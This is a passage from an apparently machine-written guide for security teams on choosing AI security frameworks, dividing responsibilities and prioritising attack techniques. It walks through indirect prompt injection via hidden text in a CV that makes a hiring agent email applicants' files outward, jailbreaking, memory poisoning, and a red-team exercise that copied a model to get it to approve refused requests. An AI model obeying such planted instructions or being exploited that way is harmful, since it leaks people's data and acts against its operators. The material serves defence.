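Two linked frameworks seem better than a merged one for now, but the links need to improve. Judging by the data file, MITRE adds them gradually and not very consistently. A team can already get most of the benefits of a merger, since MITRE also publishes ATLAS data in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, and as layers for a version of the Navigator tool. The team can load both catalogues into its own database and show them on one screen, provided that every entry keeps its original identifier, its release number and, for ATLAS, its maturity label.

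## Choosing which AI frameworks to use for which job

ATLAS and ATT&CK describe what attackers do, but they don't help much when a security team has to review the design of AI applications, specify tests or explain its gaps to management. Other organisations have published frameworks for those jobs, though few teams need all of them. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing AI agents, the replies cited ATLAS, two OWASP lists, an ISO standard and four of NIST's own publications, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

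| Job | Most useful framework | What its entries describe |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging threat reports and planning detections | ATLAS, with ATT&CK | Attackers' techniques |
| Reviewing the design of an AI application | OWASP Top 10 lists | Risks in the application |
| Specifying a test of a model | NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Classes of attack |
| Adapting a whole security programme to AI | NIST's Cyber AI Profile (still a draft) | Security outcomes |
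| Finding gaps in defences | AI Defense Matrix | Assets and ways of defending them |
| Explaining an attack that starts with prompt injection | Promptware kill chain | Stages of the attack |

### The OWASP lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers risks to programs built on large language models, and the 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first. Other entries include data and model poisoning and "unbounded consumption", in which excessive requests slow an application down or run up its computing bill. In December 2025 OWASP added a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its first entry is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes an agent's objective, and other entries cover misused tools, abused identities and poisoned memory.

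The risks on these lists are often not techniques. "Excessive agency", for example, means that an application has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. This is a weakness in the application rather than an action, so the SOC can't write a detection for it, but a developer can fix it by removing a tool. The list for language models also includes misinformation, which can occur without an attacker.

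OWASP ranks risks for applications in general, so a firm's own ranking may differ. OWASP is developing a scoring system for agentic risks, which a firm could use to rank the risks it faces, but OWASP expects the underlying list of risks to change as the technology does.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, the type of model, and the stage of the model's life cycle at which the attack happens. These distinctions matter most in testing. Suppose two people want a bank's fraud model to approve payments from a stolen card. One can only submit payments and see which go through, and the other used to work at the bank and has a copy of the model. An analyst could tag both attempts as Evade AI Model in ATLAS, but the former employee can calculate which changes will fool the model, while the outsider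 has to guess. A finding that the model "resists evasion" therefore means little unless the testers also state which of these attackers they imitated.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current final edition of NIST's taxonomy of AI attacks. NIST lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive AI, and adds a fourth class, misuse, for generative AI. Misuse means getting round a model's restrictions to obtain harmful output. The 2024 edition called this class "abuse". Vassilev told SC Media that NIST changed the name to cover more kinds of exploit and to match other standards (*NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*). According to a new section in the 2025 edition, agents share the weaknesses of ordinary language models and carry further risks because they can do more.

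On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026). Comments are due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations, and this shift in emphasis is the main change. The draft has a separate index of agentic attacks beside the general one, so that other documents can refer to individual entries. It still classifies attacks by goal, capability and knowledge.

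The draft also uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the 2025 edition used "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the change to an executive order that told federal agencies to replace the term. The draft isn't about machines smarter than people, but a search of NIST's recent publications for "AI agents" may miss it. Until NIST finishes the new edition, a team should map to the 2025 one and treat the agentic index as a preview.

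### The status of NIST's Cyber AI Profile

Many organisations plan and report their security work with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which groups security outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A CSF profile adapts these outcomes to a particular sector or technology. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues) does this for AI. The preliminary draft, published in December 2025, has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting AI-enabled attacks (Mondaq, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*). It covers these at the level of policies and controls.

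The profile is unfinished. NIST planned to release an "initial public draft", the next formal stage, during 2026. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page (the project's new name) still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no such draft. A company that writes IR 8596 into its policies today is relying on a preliminary text that NIST intends to change.

Some likely changes to the draft are known. In April, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reported more than 1,400 comments and favoured dropping the draft's three priority levels, partly because an organisation using two profiles with different priority schemes would first have to reconcile the schemes. A second *Discussion Essay* (2026), for a meeting in May, favoured adding material on agents to selected outcomes rather than giving agents their own section. Organisations can already use its examples for prompt injection.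 Under Protect, an organisation would treat all external content as untrusted and add checks before tool calls. Under Respond, it would keep a playbook for injection.

The preliminary draft also gives a rough idea of how much existing security work carries over to AI. In a comment to NIST, security professional Gideon Rasmussen counted 428 guidance entries and 151 uses of the phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", which is about 35% of the entries if each use fills one entry. NIST's example is encryption, which works the same way for a model's parameters as for any other stored data. Anyone can check this figure against a published document, which isn't possible with Vectra AI's 70%. But it only shows where NIST found nothing specific to AI, and some commenters thought the phrase hid real differences.

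### The AI Defense Matrix

A team that wants a CSF-based view of its AI defences now can use the AI Defense Matrix. Zeltser, in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, describes the grid, which he wrote with Sounil Yu. Its columns are the six CSF functions and its rows are eight kinds of AI asset:

- **AI-workload platforms**, such as the servers that train and run models.
- **AI coding and orchestration tools** on users' devices, with their plug-ins and settings.
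- **AI-generated code**.
- **AI traffic**, including prompts, tool calls and model downloads.
- **AI models**, including models rented from others.
- **Training data**.
- **Runtime AI data**, such as prompts, retrieved documents and an agent's memory.
- **AI agent identities**, with their credentials and permissions.

Each of the 48 cells in the AI Defense Matrix holds the processes and technologies that defend one kind of asset in one way. In the row for agent identities, the matrix suggests an inventory of agents under Identify, short-lived credentials under Protect, monitoring agents' behaviour under Detect and revoking credentials under Respond. A team notes which cells are empty and decides which gaps matter to the business. The matrix also helps the team decide who owns each asset.

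Zeltser and Yu included a row only where an asset needs defences beyond ordinary cybersecurity, and merged assets that the same team would defend with the same kind of tool. Zeltser has said they aren't certain their grouping is right and are surveying security leaders before the next revision. A full cell can also overstate the defence, as a green one in ATT&CK Navigator can.

### The promptware kill chain

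A kill chain divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for places to stop it. In January 2026 Ben Nassi, Bruce Schneier and Oleg Brodt proposed one for "promptware", their word for malicious prompts that behave like malware. It has five stages:

1. **Initial access**, through prompt injection.
2. **Privilege escalation**, through jailbreaking, which means getting the model to ignore its safety restrictions.
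3. **Persistence**, by planting instructions in the model's memory or in documents it retrieves.
4. **Lateral movement**, to other systems or users.
5. **Actions on objective**, such as stealing data or making payments.

An example in NIST's 2025 taxonomy shows why the later stages matter. A model reads an e-mail that instructs it to send malicious e-mails to everyone in the user's address book. A SOC analyst would recognise this as something like a computer worm, but a team that thinks of prompt injection as one bad answer from a chatbot would miss the spread to other people.

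The comparison with intrusions is looser at the second stage, because jailbreaking gives an attacker no new account or permission. It makes the model more likely to use the permissions it already has on the attacker's behalf. ATLAS already has tactics for all of this, so the kill chain is more useful for explaining an attack or planning an exercise than as another set of tags.

### What the Coalition for Secure AI found missing

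The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group run as a project of the standards body OASIS, reviewed the main frameworks from a defender's point of view in *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025). Its most common complaint was that they explain attacks and risks better than they explain what to do about them. It found that ATLAS documents attacks well but lacks the countermeasures of D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive methods. It also found that organisations using NIST's guidance can identify their risks but often struggle to reduce them. The coalition thought OWASP's list for language models was the most practical, though too narrow for other kinds of AI and hard to fit into company-wide risk management.

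It also identified three features of AI that frameworks built on ordinary software security tend to miss. Some weaknesses appear only when people interact with a system, so inspecting it beforehand won't reveal them. Models treat untrusted input as both data and instructions. Two identical copies of a model can behave differently because of their settings or the conversation so far, so a version number is less informative than it is for ordinary software.

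Parts of the review were too harsh or are now out of date. ATLAS had its own mitigations by September 2025, though no detection analytics. OWASP's list for agents and the Cyber AI Profile both came out after the review. The coalition overstated the evidence for ATLAS when it described more than 80 techniques as observed in production environments, since MITRE labels some of them only Feasible or Demonstrated. Many contributors worked for companies that sell security products, which the review says enterprises urgently need.

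### One prompt injection in three vocabularies

Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV, in white text, to e-mail the other applicants' files to an outside address, and the agent follows it.

| Framework | How it describes the attack | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS (release 2026.07) | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), in its indirect form, followed by exfiltration through a tool call | Which design decision made the theft possible |
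| OWASP (LLM list, 2025 edition) | Prompt Injection (LLM01), made worse by Excessive Agency (LLM06) | The order of events, and whether real attackers do this |
| NIST (2025 edition) | Indirect prompt injection by an attacker who controls a document the model reads and wants private data | What happens elsewhere in the network, and which part of the application to fix |

The SOC would get the most from the ATLAS description, because it separates the injection from the theft and each step may leave its own evidence. The developers would get more from OWASP's, because they can use its category of excessive agency to ask why a program that screens CVs can send e-mail to strangers. Removing that ability would have stopped the theft even if the injection had succeeded. The NIST description is the most useful for a tester. The applicant never typed anything into the agent and needed to know very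 little about the model, so a test that only enters hostile text in a chat window would miss this route.

None of the three descriptions gives the chance that the hidden text will work, so the company has to measure it.

Another NIST publication classifies the same event differently. In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies issued practices for handling agents that break their operators' rules. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these define a "control incident" by an agent's *uninstructed* actions, and actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed because an attacker gave the instruction. The theft of the applicants' files would therefore be a security incident but not in itself a control incident. A team that writes "NIST category" in a report without naming the publication could easily confuse the two classifications.

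### What each added vocabulary costs

Each framework a team adopts adds maintenance work. If each one needs a crosswalk to every other, *n* frameworks need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks. ATT&CK and ATLAS need one, adding OWASP and NIST makes six, and a fifth framework makes ten. Linking the other four only to ATLAS would reduce the ten to four, but ATLAS changes monthly, so each of those four could need checking twelve times a year.

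A framework's categories can also change between versions. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticised fragmented guidance and gaps in how ATLAS and OWASP cover agents, and introduced another taxonomy. The taxonomy's first version separated prompt injection from jailbreaking. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announced that the second version had merged them because the distinction was hard to apply in practice. The change may well be sensible, but ATLAS has a separate technique for each, so anyone who had mapped Cisco's categories to ATLAS had to redo that part of the work. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly wrote that teams spend time reconciling terms that they could have spent building defences. It called for frameworks to converge, though Cisco's experience suggests this will be slow.

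There are still good reasons to use more than one vocabulary, as the job-application example shows, and doing so doesn't always require a crosswalk between them. Developers can work through an OWASP list in a design review without the SOC ever seeing the result. But once a team stores a framework's labels in its incident records, detection rules or reports, someone has to keep them correct. It takes less work to store only ATT&CK and ATLAS identifiers and use the other frameworks as references or checklists.

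### Recommendations for three kinds of organisation

**A firm that only buys AI services** needs ATT&CK, ATLAS and perhaps the AI Defense Matrix, but NIST's taxonomy would add little. Its analysts can use ATLAS to read threat reports and record incidents, and reviewing the matrix once a year should be enough to find the main gaps. The row for training data will probably be empty, but those for AI traffic, runtime data and agent identities still matter, because staff send company data to outside services and may give agents access to their accounts. Rasmussen asked NIST to label the profile's guidance for "AI Consumer" and "AI Developer" because some controls don't apply to a firm that only buys. The firm also depends on its suppliers' defences. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests asking suppliers how they manage model versions, what they do when a model produces harmful output and whether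 they document its limitations.

**A firm that builds applications on other companies' models** should also use the OWASP lists before each release. The list for language models is enough for a chatbot that only answers questions. If the application can call tools, the developers need the agentic list as well. This firm has more use for ATLAS than a buyer does, because it can record its own application's prompts and tool calls and write detections for them. The promptware kill chain is worth using for planning exercises, particularly for agents that have memory or can send messages.

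**A firm that trains models** should add NIST's taxonomy, using the 2025 edition for now. The firm chooses the training data and often decides who may query the model, so it has to deal with poisoning and privacy attacks itself rather than leave them to a supplier. Each test report should state the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. For a fraud classifier, the taxonomy's section on predictive AI and the ATLAS techniques for evasion and poisoning will be more useful than OWASP's list for language models, which will be of little help.

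Large organisations often belong to all three groups. A bank might train its own fraud model, build a customer chatbot on a rented language model and buy a coding assistant for its programmers. It should choose frameworks for each system separately, so that the coding assistant's team doesn't have to fill in a taxonomy meant for people who train models.

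## Assigning responsibility and dealing with organisational obstacles

Once a team has chosen its frameworks, it has to assign the work, much of which doesn't clearly belong to one department. In the case of the agent that screens job applications, a SOC analyst would recognise the theft of the applicants' files but may not know that text in a CV can act as instructions to a model. The machine-learning engineers who built the agent know this, but they tend to treat odd behaviour as a bug to fix rather than an incident to report. If the company rents the model, the supplier may hold the only full record of its inputs.

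### Three early studies of practitioners

Researchers at Microsoft were the first to ask how organisations divide this work. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who in small firms were sometimes the same person. All 28 considered the security of AI important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it and only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction has 25 of 28, which doesn't match its own table.)

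Many of these organisations assumed that somebody else had dealt with the problem. Security analysts expected popular libraries such as TensorFlow to resist attacks already, because large companies publish them. Ten of the organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Kumar and colleagues proposed extending ATT&CK to cover attacks on models, so that analysts could see them alongside conventional attacks. MITRE and Microsoft built the predecessor of ATLAS in the same year. The sample left out start-ups, and 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, so the average firm was probably less prepared than those surveyed.

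For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half didn't know about attacks on models, all but one had never implemented a defence, and none monitored a model for attacks. One described the company's security team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. Asked who should defend the model, others named the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. Only one interviewee's organisation had a team for defending models.

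This isolation matters most for poisoning. The attacker corrupts the data while one team is collecting them, a second team could catch the problem before training, and a third team runs the product where the damage appears. Several of the data scientists didn't know how their employer had collected the data they used. Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small group of freelancers, but the obstacles they describe match those in the Microsoft interviews.

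*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger survey of 139 practitioners, of whom 82% reported knowledge of machine learning and 34.5% knowledge of security. Organisations had more safeguards, such as fail-safe plans and incident response, if they had used AI for longer, thought an attack more likely or had already seen someone circumvent an AI system. Their size made no measurable difference. Some firms may therefore act only after an incident, although a single survey can't show which came first.

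### What surveys from 2026 add

Recent surveys show that organisations now pay for AI security but often haven't decided who is in charge of it. Their questions and respondents differ from those of the early studies, so the figures don't form a trend. The most useful survey is by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. Its *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* reports that 28% of respondents held the board or executives ultimately responsible for AI, 18% named the chief information or technology officer, 13% named the chief information security officer (CISO), and 20% did not know. Intelligibberish's *56% of Security Teams Can't Tell You How Fast They'd Kill Their AI* (2026) puts the sample at 3,400 people in audit, governance, security and privacy, who should be better placed to know than most employees.

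The security vendor Acuvity AI found something similar in a survey reported by Security Magazine. CISOs led AI security in 14.5% of firms, behind chief information officers, chief data officers and infrastructure teams. Leaders and staff can also disagree about whether anyone is in charge. In the 2026 AI survey by SANS, a security training institute, half of leaders believed a formal programme existed, but practitioners disagreed.

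Security teams now use AI themselves. *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the share of respondents to the SANS survey who actively use AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year. An assistant that reads suspicious e-mails for the SOC can be exposed to a prompt injection in one of them, so the SOC should be among the first to register its own AI tools.

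### Government guidance on using the existing programme

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States tell organisations to handle AI security within established cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems run on software, hardware and networks like any other IT, so access control, monitoring and incident response still apply.

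The guidance supports using ATT&CK and ATLAS together but doesn't explain how to combine them. It recommends ATLAS and OWASP's material for modelling threats to agents, and lists ATT&CK and D3FEND in an appendix on an organisation's preparatory work. It also warns that ATLAS focuses on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. That warning was already partly out of date, because MITRE had been adding agent techniques since September 2025.

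The agencies point out that rules designed for people do not always work for AI agents, and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also ask organisations to define risk ownership in their policies and to test how they would contain a compromised agent. But they address their advice to developers, vendors and operators, and a bank may be all three, so it still has to decide which of its teams does what.

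### Who does what

The table below proposes how to divide five tasks. The division is a judgement based on who has the necessary knowledge and access, and in a small firm one person may fill several columns. Each task has one lead because Mink and colleagues found that defending models tended to go undone when nobody was clearly responsible for it.

| Task | SOC | Machine-learning engineering | Application security | Supplier | Risk management |
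|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Reports AI services it sees in network records | Registers models and training data | Registers agents and their tools | Names the models behind its product | **Leads**, and chases missing entries |
| Threat model | Adds techniques from recent incidents | Explains how the model learns and who can query it | **Leads** | Describes its defences and their limits | Accepts or rejects the remaining risk |
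| Logging | **Leads**: says what it needs and checks that it arrives | Builds the logging into the system | Makes it a condition of release | Provides its own logs in an agreed time | Sets limits on storing personal data |
| Triage | **Leads** | Answers calls about model behaviour | Explains what the agent is allowed to do | Answers an emergency contact | Decides on notifying regulators and customers |
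| Model rollback | Saves evidence first | **Leads**, and keeps a version it trusts | Tests the restored system | Restores or pins a version of a rented model | Agrees in advance how long the business can do without the model |

Logging is the hardest of these to assign. Machine-learning engineers have to write the code, but engineers told Mink and colleagues that their projects left no time for security. The SOC is the first to notice when a record is missing. Rollback belongs with the engineers because they already put models into production. In *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for building security into machine-learning work, the engineer who deploys models also monitors and updates them.

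There is weak evidence that clear ownership helps. Okoone's *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow* describes a survey that compared CISOs who felt confident about managing AI risk over the next two years with those who didn't. Ownership of AI governance was clearly defined for 74% of the confident group and 40% of the others. However, the confident group also had better-staffed teams and more control over budgets, so ownership may not be the cause, and greater confidence does not necessarily mean fewer incidents.

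### A suspected prompt injection at 2 a.m.

Suppose that one night the job-application agent starts e-mailing other applicants' files to an outside address. With the responsibilities above, the handover could go as follows.

| Time | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | SOC analyst | Sees the alert and checks whether an employee asked for the e-mails |
| 02:10 | SOC analyst | Turns off the agent's e-mail tool, using authority the company granted in advance |
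| 02:20 | SOC analyst | Saves the CV, prompts, tool calls, agent memory and model version, then calls the on-call engineer |
| 02:40 | Machine-learning engineer | Checks whether the CV's text reached the model before the first e-mail, and searches the agent's memory for planted instructions |
| 03:00 | SOC analyst | Asks the supplier's emergency contact to preserve its logs of the session |
| 03:15 | Risk manager | Decides whether the theft creates a legal duty to notify anyone, and whether the agent stays off |
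| 09:00 | Application security | Takes over the permanent fix, such as removing the e-mail tool |

The analyst doesn't need to understand the model to do this. A four-line message to the engineer can say what the agent did, what the analyst has turned off and where the evidence is, and ask whether text from this file reached the model before the first e-mail. Without that question, the engineer may spend the night looking for a software fault.

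The logs may look normal even after an attack. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an attacker misuses a procurement agent that has too many permissions, and the audit records appear legitimate because the agent acted under its own trusted identity. The analyst should therefore ask who wanted the action, as well as whether the account had permission. The engineer also cannot rule out an injection by running the CV through the agent again and seeing nothing happen, because the same text can fail several times before it works.

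Rolling back the model would probably be a mistake here, because the injection changed the model's input and an earlier version would very likely follow the same injected instructions. The engineer has to remove the CV and anything it added to the agent's memory. Rollback is the remedy for poisoning, when the model itself has learned something harmful.

The 02:10 step is the most likely to fail. Turning off a recruitment tool overnight does little harm, but turning off a fraud model lets payments through unchecked, and an analyst shouldn't have to weigh that alone. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 12% had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI that their organisation tested regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. An exercise in working hours, using the real telephone numbers,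 would show whether the plan works. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also calls for such exercises and for separate playbooks for suppliers and the companies that use their systems. It describes current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

### Missing skills

Corsica Technologies' *AI Security and Exposure* reports that half of the CISOs in a 2026 survey named a lack of internal expertise as an obstacle to securing AI, and 17% named budget. Corsica sells IT services, so it benefits from reports of a shortage of expertise, but the early studies describe the same shortage.

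Misunderstanding how a model can be attacked can be more dangerous than not knowing. An engineer interviewed by Mink and colleagues worked for a firm that let outsiders query its models over the internet, but believed that an attacker would need to get deep into the company's systems to deceive a model. An attacker could have done it through the public connection. A security analyst would probably have asked who could reach the model, and the engineer could have explained what an outsider can do with its answers.

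Training is the obvious remedy. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) built two hacking puzzles in which students poison a model's training data. The puzzles held the interest of students at Carnegie Mellon University, but this doesn't show that they make anyone better at handling an incident. The paper also reports a survey of professionals, in which those with a security education worried more about attacks on models, while an education in machine learning made no significant difference. The survey had only 12 respondents, some recruited at a conference in 2023, so this result is suggestive at best.

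Greater concern about attacks on AI models may not make systems safer. In a 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that people who knew about such attacks were more concerned about them. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data, and found that knowledge of AI security had no influence on that access.

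Mink and colleagues recommend placing people with an interest in security inside machine-learning teams. The evidence they cite comes from ordinary software, where a survey of app developers found that involving security experts was a key factor in more frequent security updates, although fewer than a quarter of the developers had access to one. A SOC can try a smaller version by inviting one machine-learning engineer to its incident reviews and sending one analyst to the engineers' design meetings. None of Mink and colleagues' interviewees reported security staff taking part in their companies' learning events, so even this would be new in many places.

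### AI used without approval

Staff often start using an AI service before anyone has assessed it. In Acuvity's survey, 49% of respondents expected an incident involving such "shadow AI". The SOC can't investigate an agent it doesn't know about, and the employee who set it up may be reluctant to report a problem with it.

The joint guidance recommends that organisations keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents running, and deny access to any unlisted ones. This can work for agents that need company credentials, because the organisation controls those, but it won't stop an employee from pasting a contract into a public chatbot on a personal phone. A ban may also make people hide what they use. It seems better to offer an approved service that does the same job and a short period in which staff can register tools without penalty. The guidance reports no results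 for registries, and the surveys measure how worried people are about unapproved AI, not which remedies reduce its use.

### Dependence on suppliers

Cloud companies publish tables showing which security tasks belong to them and which to the customer. This division is less clear for AI agents. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), developers often leave security to the model, through vague instructions, or to users who can't fully judge the risk. In the job-application case, a developer may have told the model to "protect personal data" and assumed that was enough.

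A company that rents a model can ask for four things in its contract: access to the logs of its own sessions, a minimum time for which the supplier keeps them, an emergency contact who answers at night, and notice before the model changes. Notice matters to the SOC because a new model can alter an agent's behaviour even if the company has changed nothing. Large suppliers may refuse to negotiate with a small customer. The company can then record prompts and tool calls itself before sending them to the supplier, and limit what the agent may do. It can also use these records to investigate if the supplier is slow to answer.

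### Alert overload and budgets

Many SOCs already receive more alerts than they can read, so they have reason to be wary of another source. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports that earlier studies of practitioners attributed the low use of AI in SOCs to unreliable alarms and to models that teams couldn't test adequately. Filters that look for prompt injection are often models too, so they may raise the same concerns.

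Even an accurate filter produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If an agent reads 10,000 documents a day and a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of them, that makes 50 false alarms a day, or about 1,500 a month. If the filter catches one real injection a month, about one alert in 1,500 is genuine, and analysts will soon stop reading the alerts. The SOC could instead receive an alert only when the agent reads a flagged document and then tries to send data outside the company. If one false alarm in 100 meets that condition, the SOC will receive one every two days. However, it will miss an injection that only changes the agent's answer, such as one that moves a candidate to the top of the list. The agencies similarly advise prioritising cases in which a guardrail triggers or a human reviewer refuses an action, but they give no figures on how much work this saves.

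Budgets create a less obvious obstacle. In a 2026 survey reported by SecurityBrief, 78% of organisations paid for AI security out of existing security budgets, 1% had a dedicated budget and 21% planned one. Spending a month on an agent's logs does not raise ATT&CK coverage, so a manager whose budget depends on that coverage has less reason to do it.

A dedicated budget would solve this, but few organisations have tried one. Another option is to charge the cost to the project that introduces the AI system, by making logging and a tested off-switch conditions of release. Mink and colleagues' interviews give some support for this, because their interviewees learned and did what a project, a client or a certificate required. One took security courses only because large clients demanded them. The requirements almost never covered attacks on models. The conditions should be modest, however, because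 a long list would encourage teams to avoid the process.

### Whether attacks on models are common enough to matter

A SOC manager can accept all of this and still prefer to spend the money on protecting against stolen passwords. The evidence for that view is stronger than AI security vendors usually admit. Of the 139 practitioners in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 (17.3%) said somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems, but when asked for details, only five (3.6%) described an attack on a model. Two of those five described image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Other reports described data breaches or stolen computing power, or were too vague to classify.

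The research literature can also exaggerate the danger. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that researchers often assume attackers can alter more training data, or send a model more queries, than companies allow in practice. Some of the more alarming recent statistics measure something other than attacks on AI systems. RegTech Analyst's *Why AI governance is now a top security priority* reports that 75% of security leaders had experienced or suspected an "AI-related" incident, and its first example is an accidental leak by Samsung employees. In the SANS survey, 78% of organisations faced AI-enabled attacks, which may not affect their own AI systems. On these figures, a team with one free analyst would do better to improve its phishing defences.

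None of Mink and colleagues' interviewees monitored their models for attacks, which weakens the low count as evidence of safety. The lack of monitoring doesn't show that there were attacks to find, but documented cases show that attacks do happen. Mink and colleagues list attackers who poisoned the malware-detection service VirusTotal so that it flagged harmless files, and others who fooled the face recognition of the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate its customers. Attackers may also deceive models without any knowledge of the research. An interviewee in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) described ordinary criminals committing semi-automated fraud through gaps in an AI system, probably without knowing that adversarial machine learning exists as a field. A company would most likely record that as fraud, so a count of attacks on AI would miss it.

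The sceptical figures come from before companies gave language models tools. Poisoning a firm's private training data requires access that most attackers lack, and Grosse and colleagues' respondents often dismissed the threat for that reason. But a stranger can attack the job-application agent just by applying for a job. Scepticism is therefore reasonable for a sales-forecasting model that only employees can reach, and much less so for an agent that reads messages from the public and can send data out. There is still no reliable count of how often criminals attack such agents, so a manager has to judge the risk by what outsiders can reach and what they could get the agent to do.

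## Listing AI systems and choosing which techniques to cover first

ATLAS release 2026.05 has about 170 techniques and sub-techniques, too many for most SOCs to write detections for. ATT&CK users have the same problem on a larger scale. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, in *Top ATT&CK Techniques*, calls defending against every technique impractical and offers a calculator that produces a top ten for a particular organisation. The calculator covers only ATT&CK, but a team can make a similar list for its AI systems in five steps:

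1. List the AI systems that the company builds, rents or buys.
2. Record what each system can read and what it can do.
3. Discard the techniques that cannot work against it.
4. Rank the techniques that remain.
5. Set a cut-off that matches the time the team has.

### What to record about each system

An inventory of AI systems needs more than product names to be useful for choosing techniques, whether risk management keeps it, as proposed above, or another team does. Six fields provide most of the information needed.

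| Field | What to record | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Who supplies the model and any add-ons | Whether AI Supply Chain Compromise applies |
| Training | Whether the firm trains the model, and on whose data | Whether Poison Training Data applies |
| Untrusted input | Who can query the system, and where outsiders can leave content that it reads | Whether prompt injection, evasion or extraction applies |
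| Tools and credentials | What the system can do without approval, and which accounts and keys it holds | Whether an attacker can steal or destroy data through it |
| Memory | What carries over between sessions, and who can write to it | Whether planted instructions can persist |
| Wrong output | The worst plausible result of a wrong answer or action | How high to rank the techniques that apply |

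CyberDefenders similarly links attacks to how a system is exposed. A public interface exposes the model to extraction and evasion, retraining on users' data exposes it to poisoning, and connecting a language model to tools lets a prompt injection cause real actions.

The last field matters even for systems that don't look dangerous. CyberDefenders describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that approved or refused requests for cloud resources. The testers queried the model until they could copy it, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to get the real model to approve requests it should have refused. An inventory entry that read "internal classifier, no tools" would not have shown that the model's decisions controlled access to computing resources.

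MITRE's investigation of the AI agent OpenClaw shows how much detail the other fields need. OpenClaw kept web pages, users' commands and the output of add-ons in the same memory, with no record of which to trust and no expiry date. The same agent read untrusted content and carried out privileged actions, and it needed no approval to delete files, use credentials or send data out. An entry that says only that the agent has memory would leave out most of this. It should also say where memories come from, how long they last and which actions they can influence.

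One product may also need several entries. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft that its community maintains, separately lists the program that runs the agent, the gateway that authenticates users, the connections to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and the marketplace for add-ons. Outsiders can reach these parts in different ways. A data-flow diagram makes those routes easier to see, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* recommends drawing one before choosing techniques. The team marks the components whose failure would defeat the system's purpose, then looks for techniques that could affect them.

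### Discarding what cannot apply

A team should discard a technique only if the system lacks something the attack needs. Prompt injection needs a model that follows instructions in text, so it can't work against a fraud classifier that reads amounts, dates and card numbers. Poison Training Data needs training data an attacker can influence, so a firm that rents a model and never retrains it can discard the technique for its own data. The supplier's data may still be poisoned, but that risk belongs under AI Supply Chain Compromise.

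The team should keep a technique even if they have never seen it used or the supplier filters for it, because those facts affect how likely it is to succeed, which the ranking should account for. The team should also record the reason for each discard, such as "no memory between sessions". If a developer later turns memory on, the team can search for that phrase to find the techniques to put back.

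### Using the maturity labels

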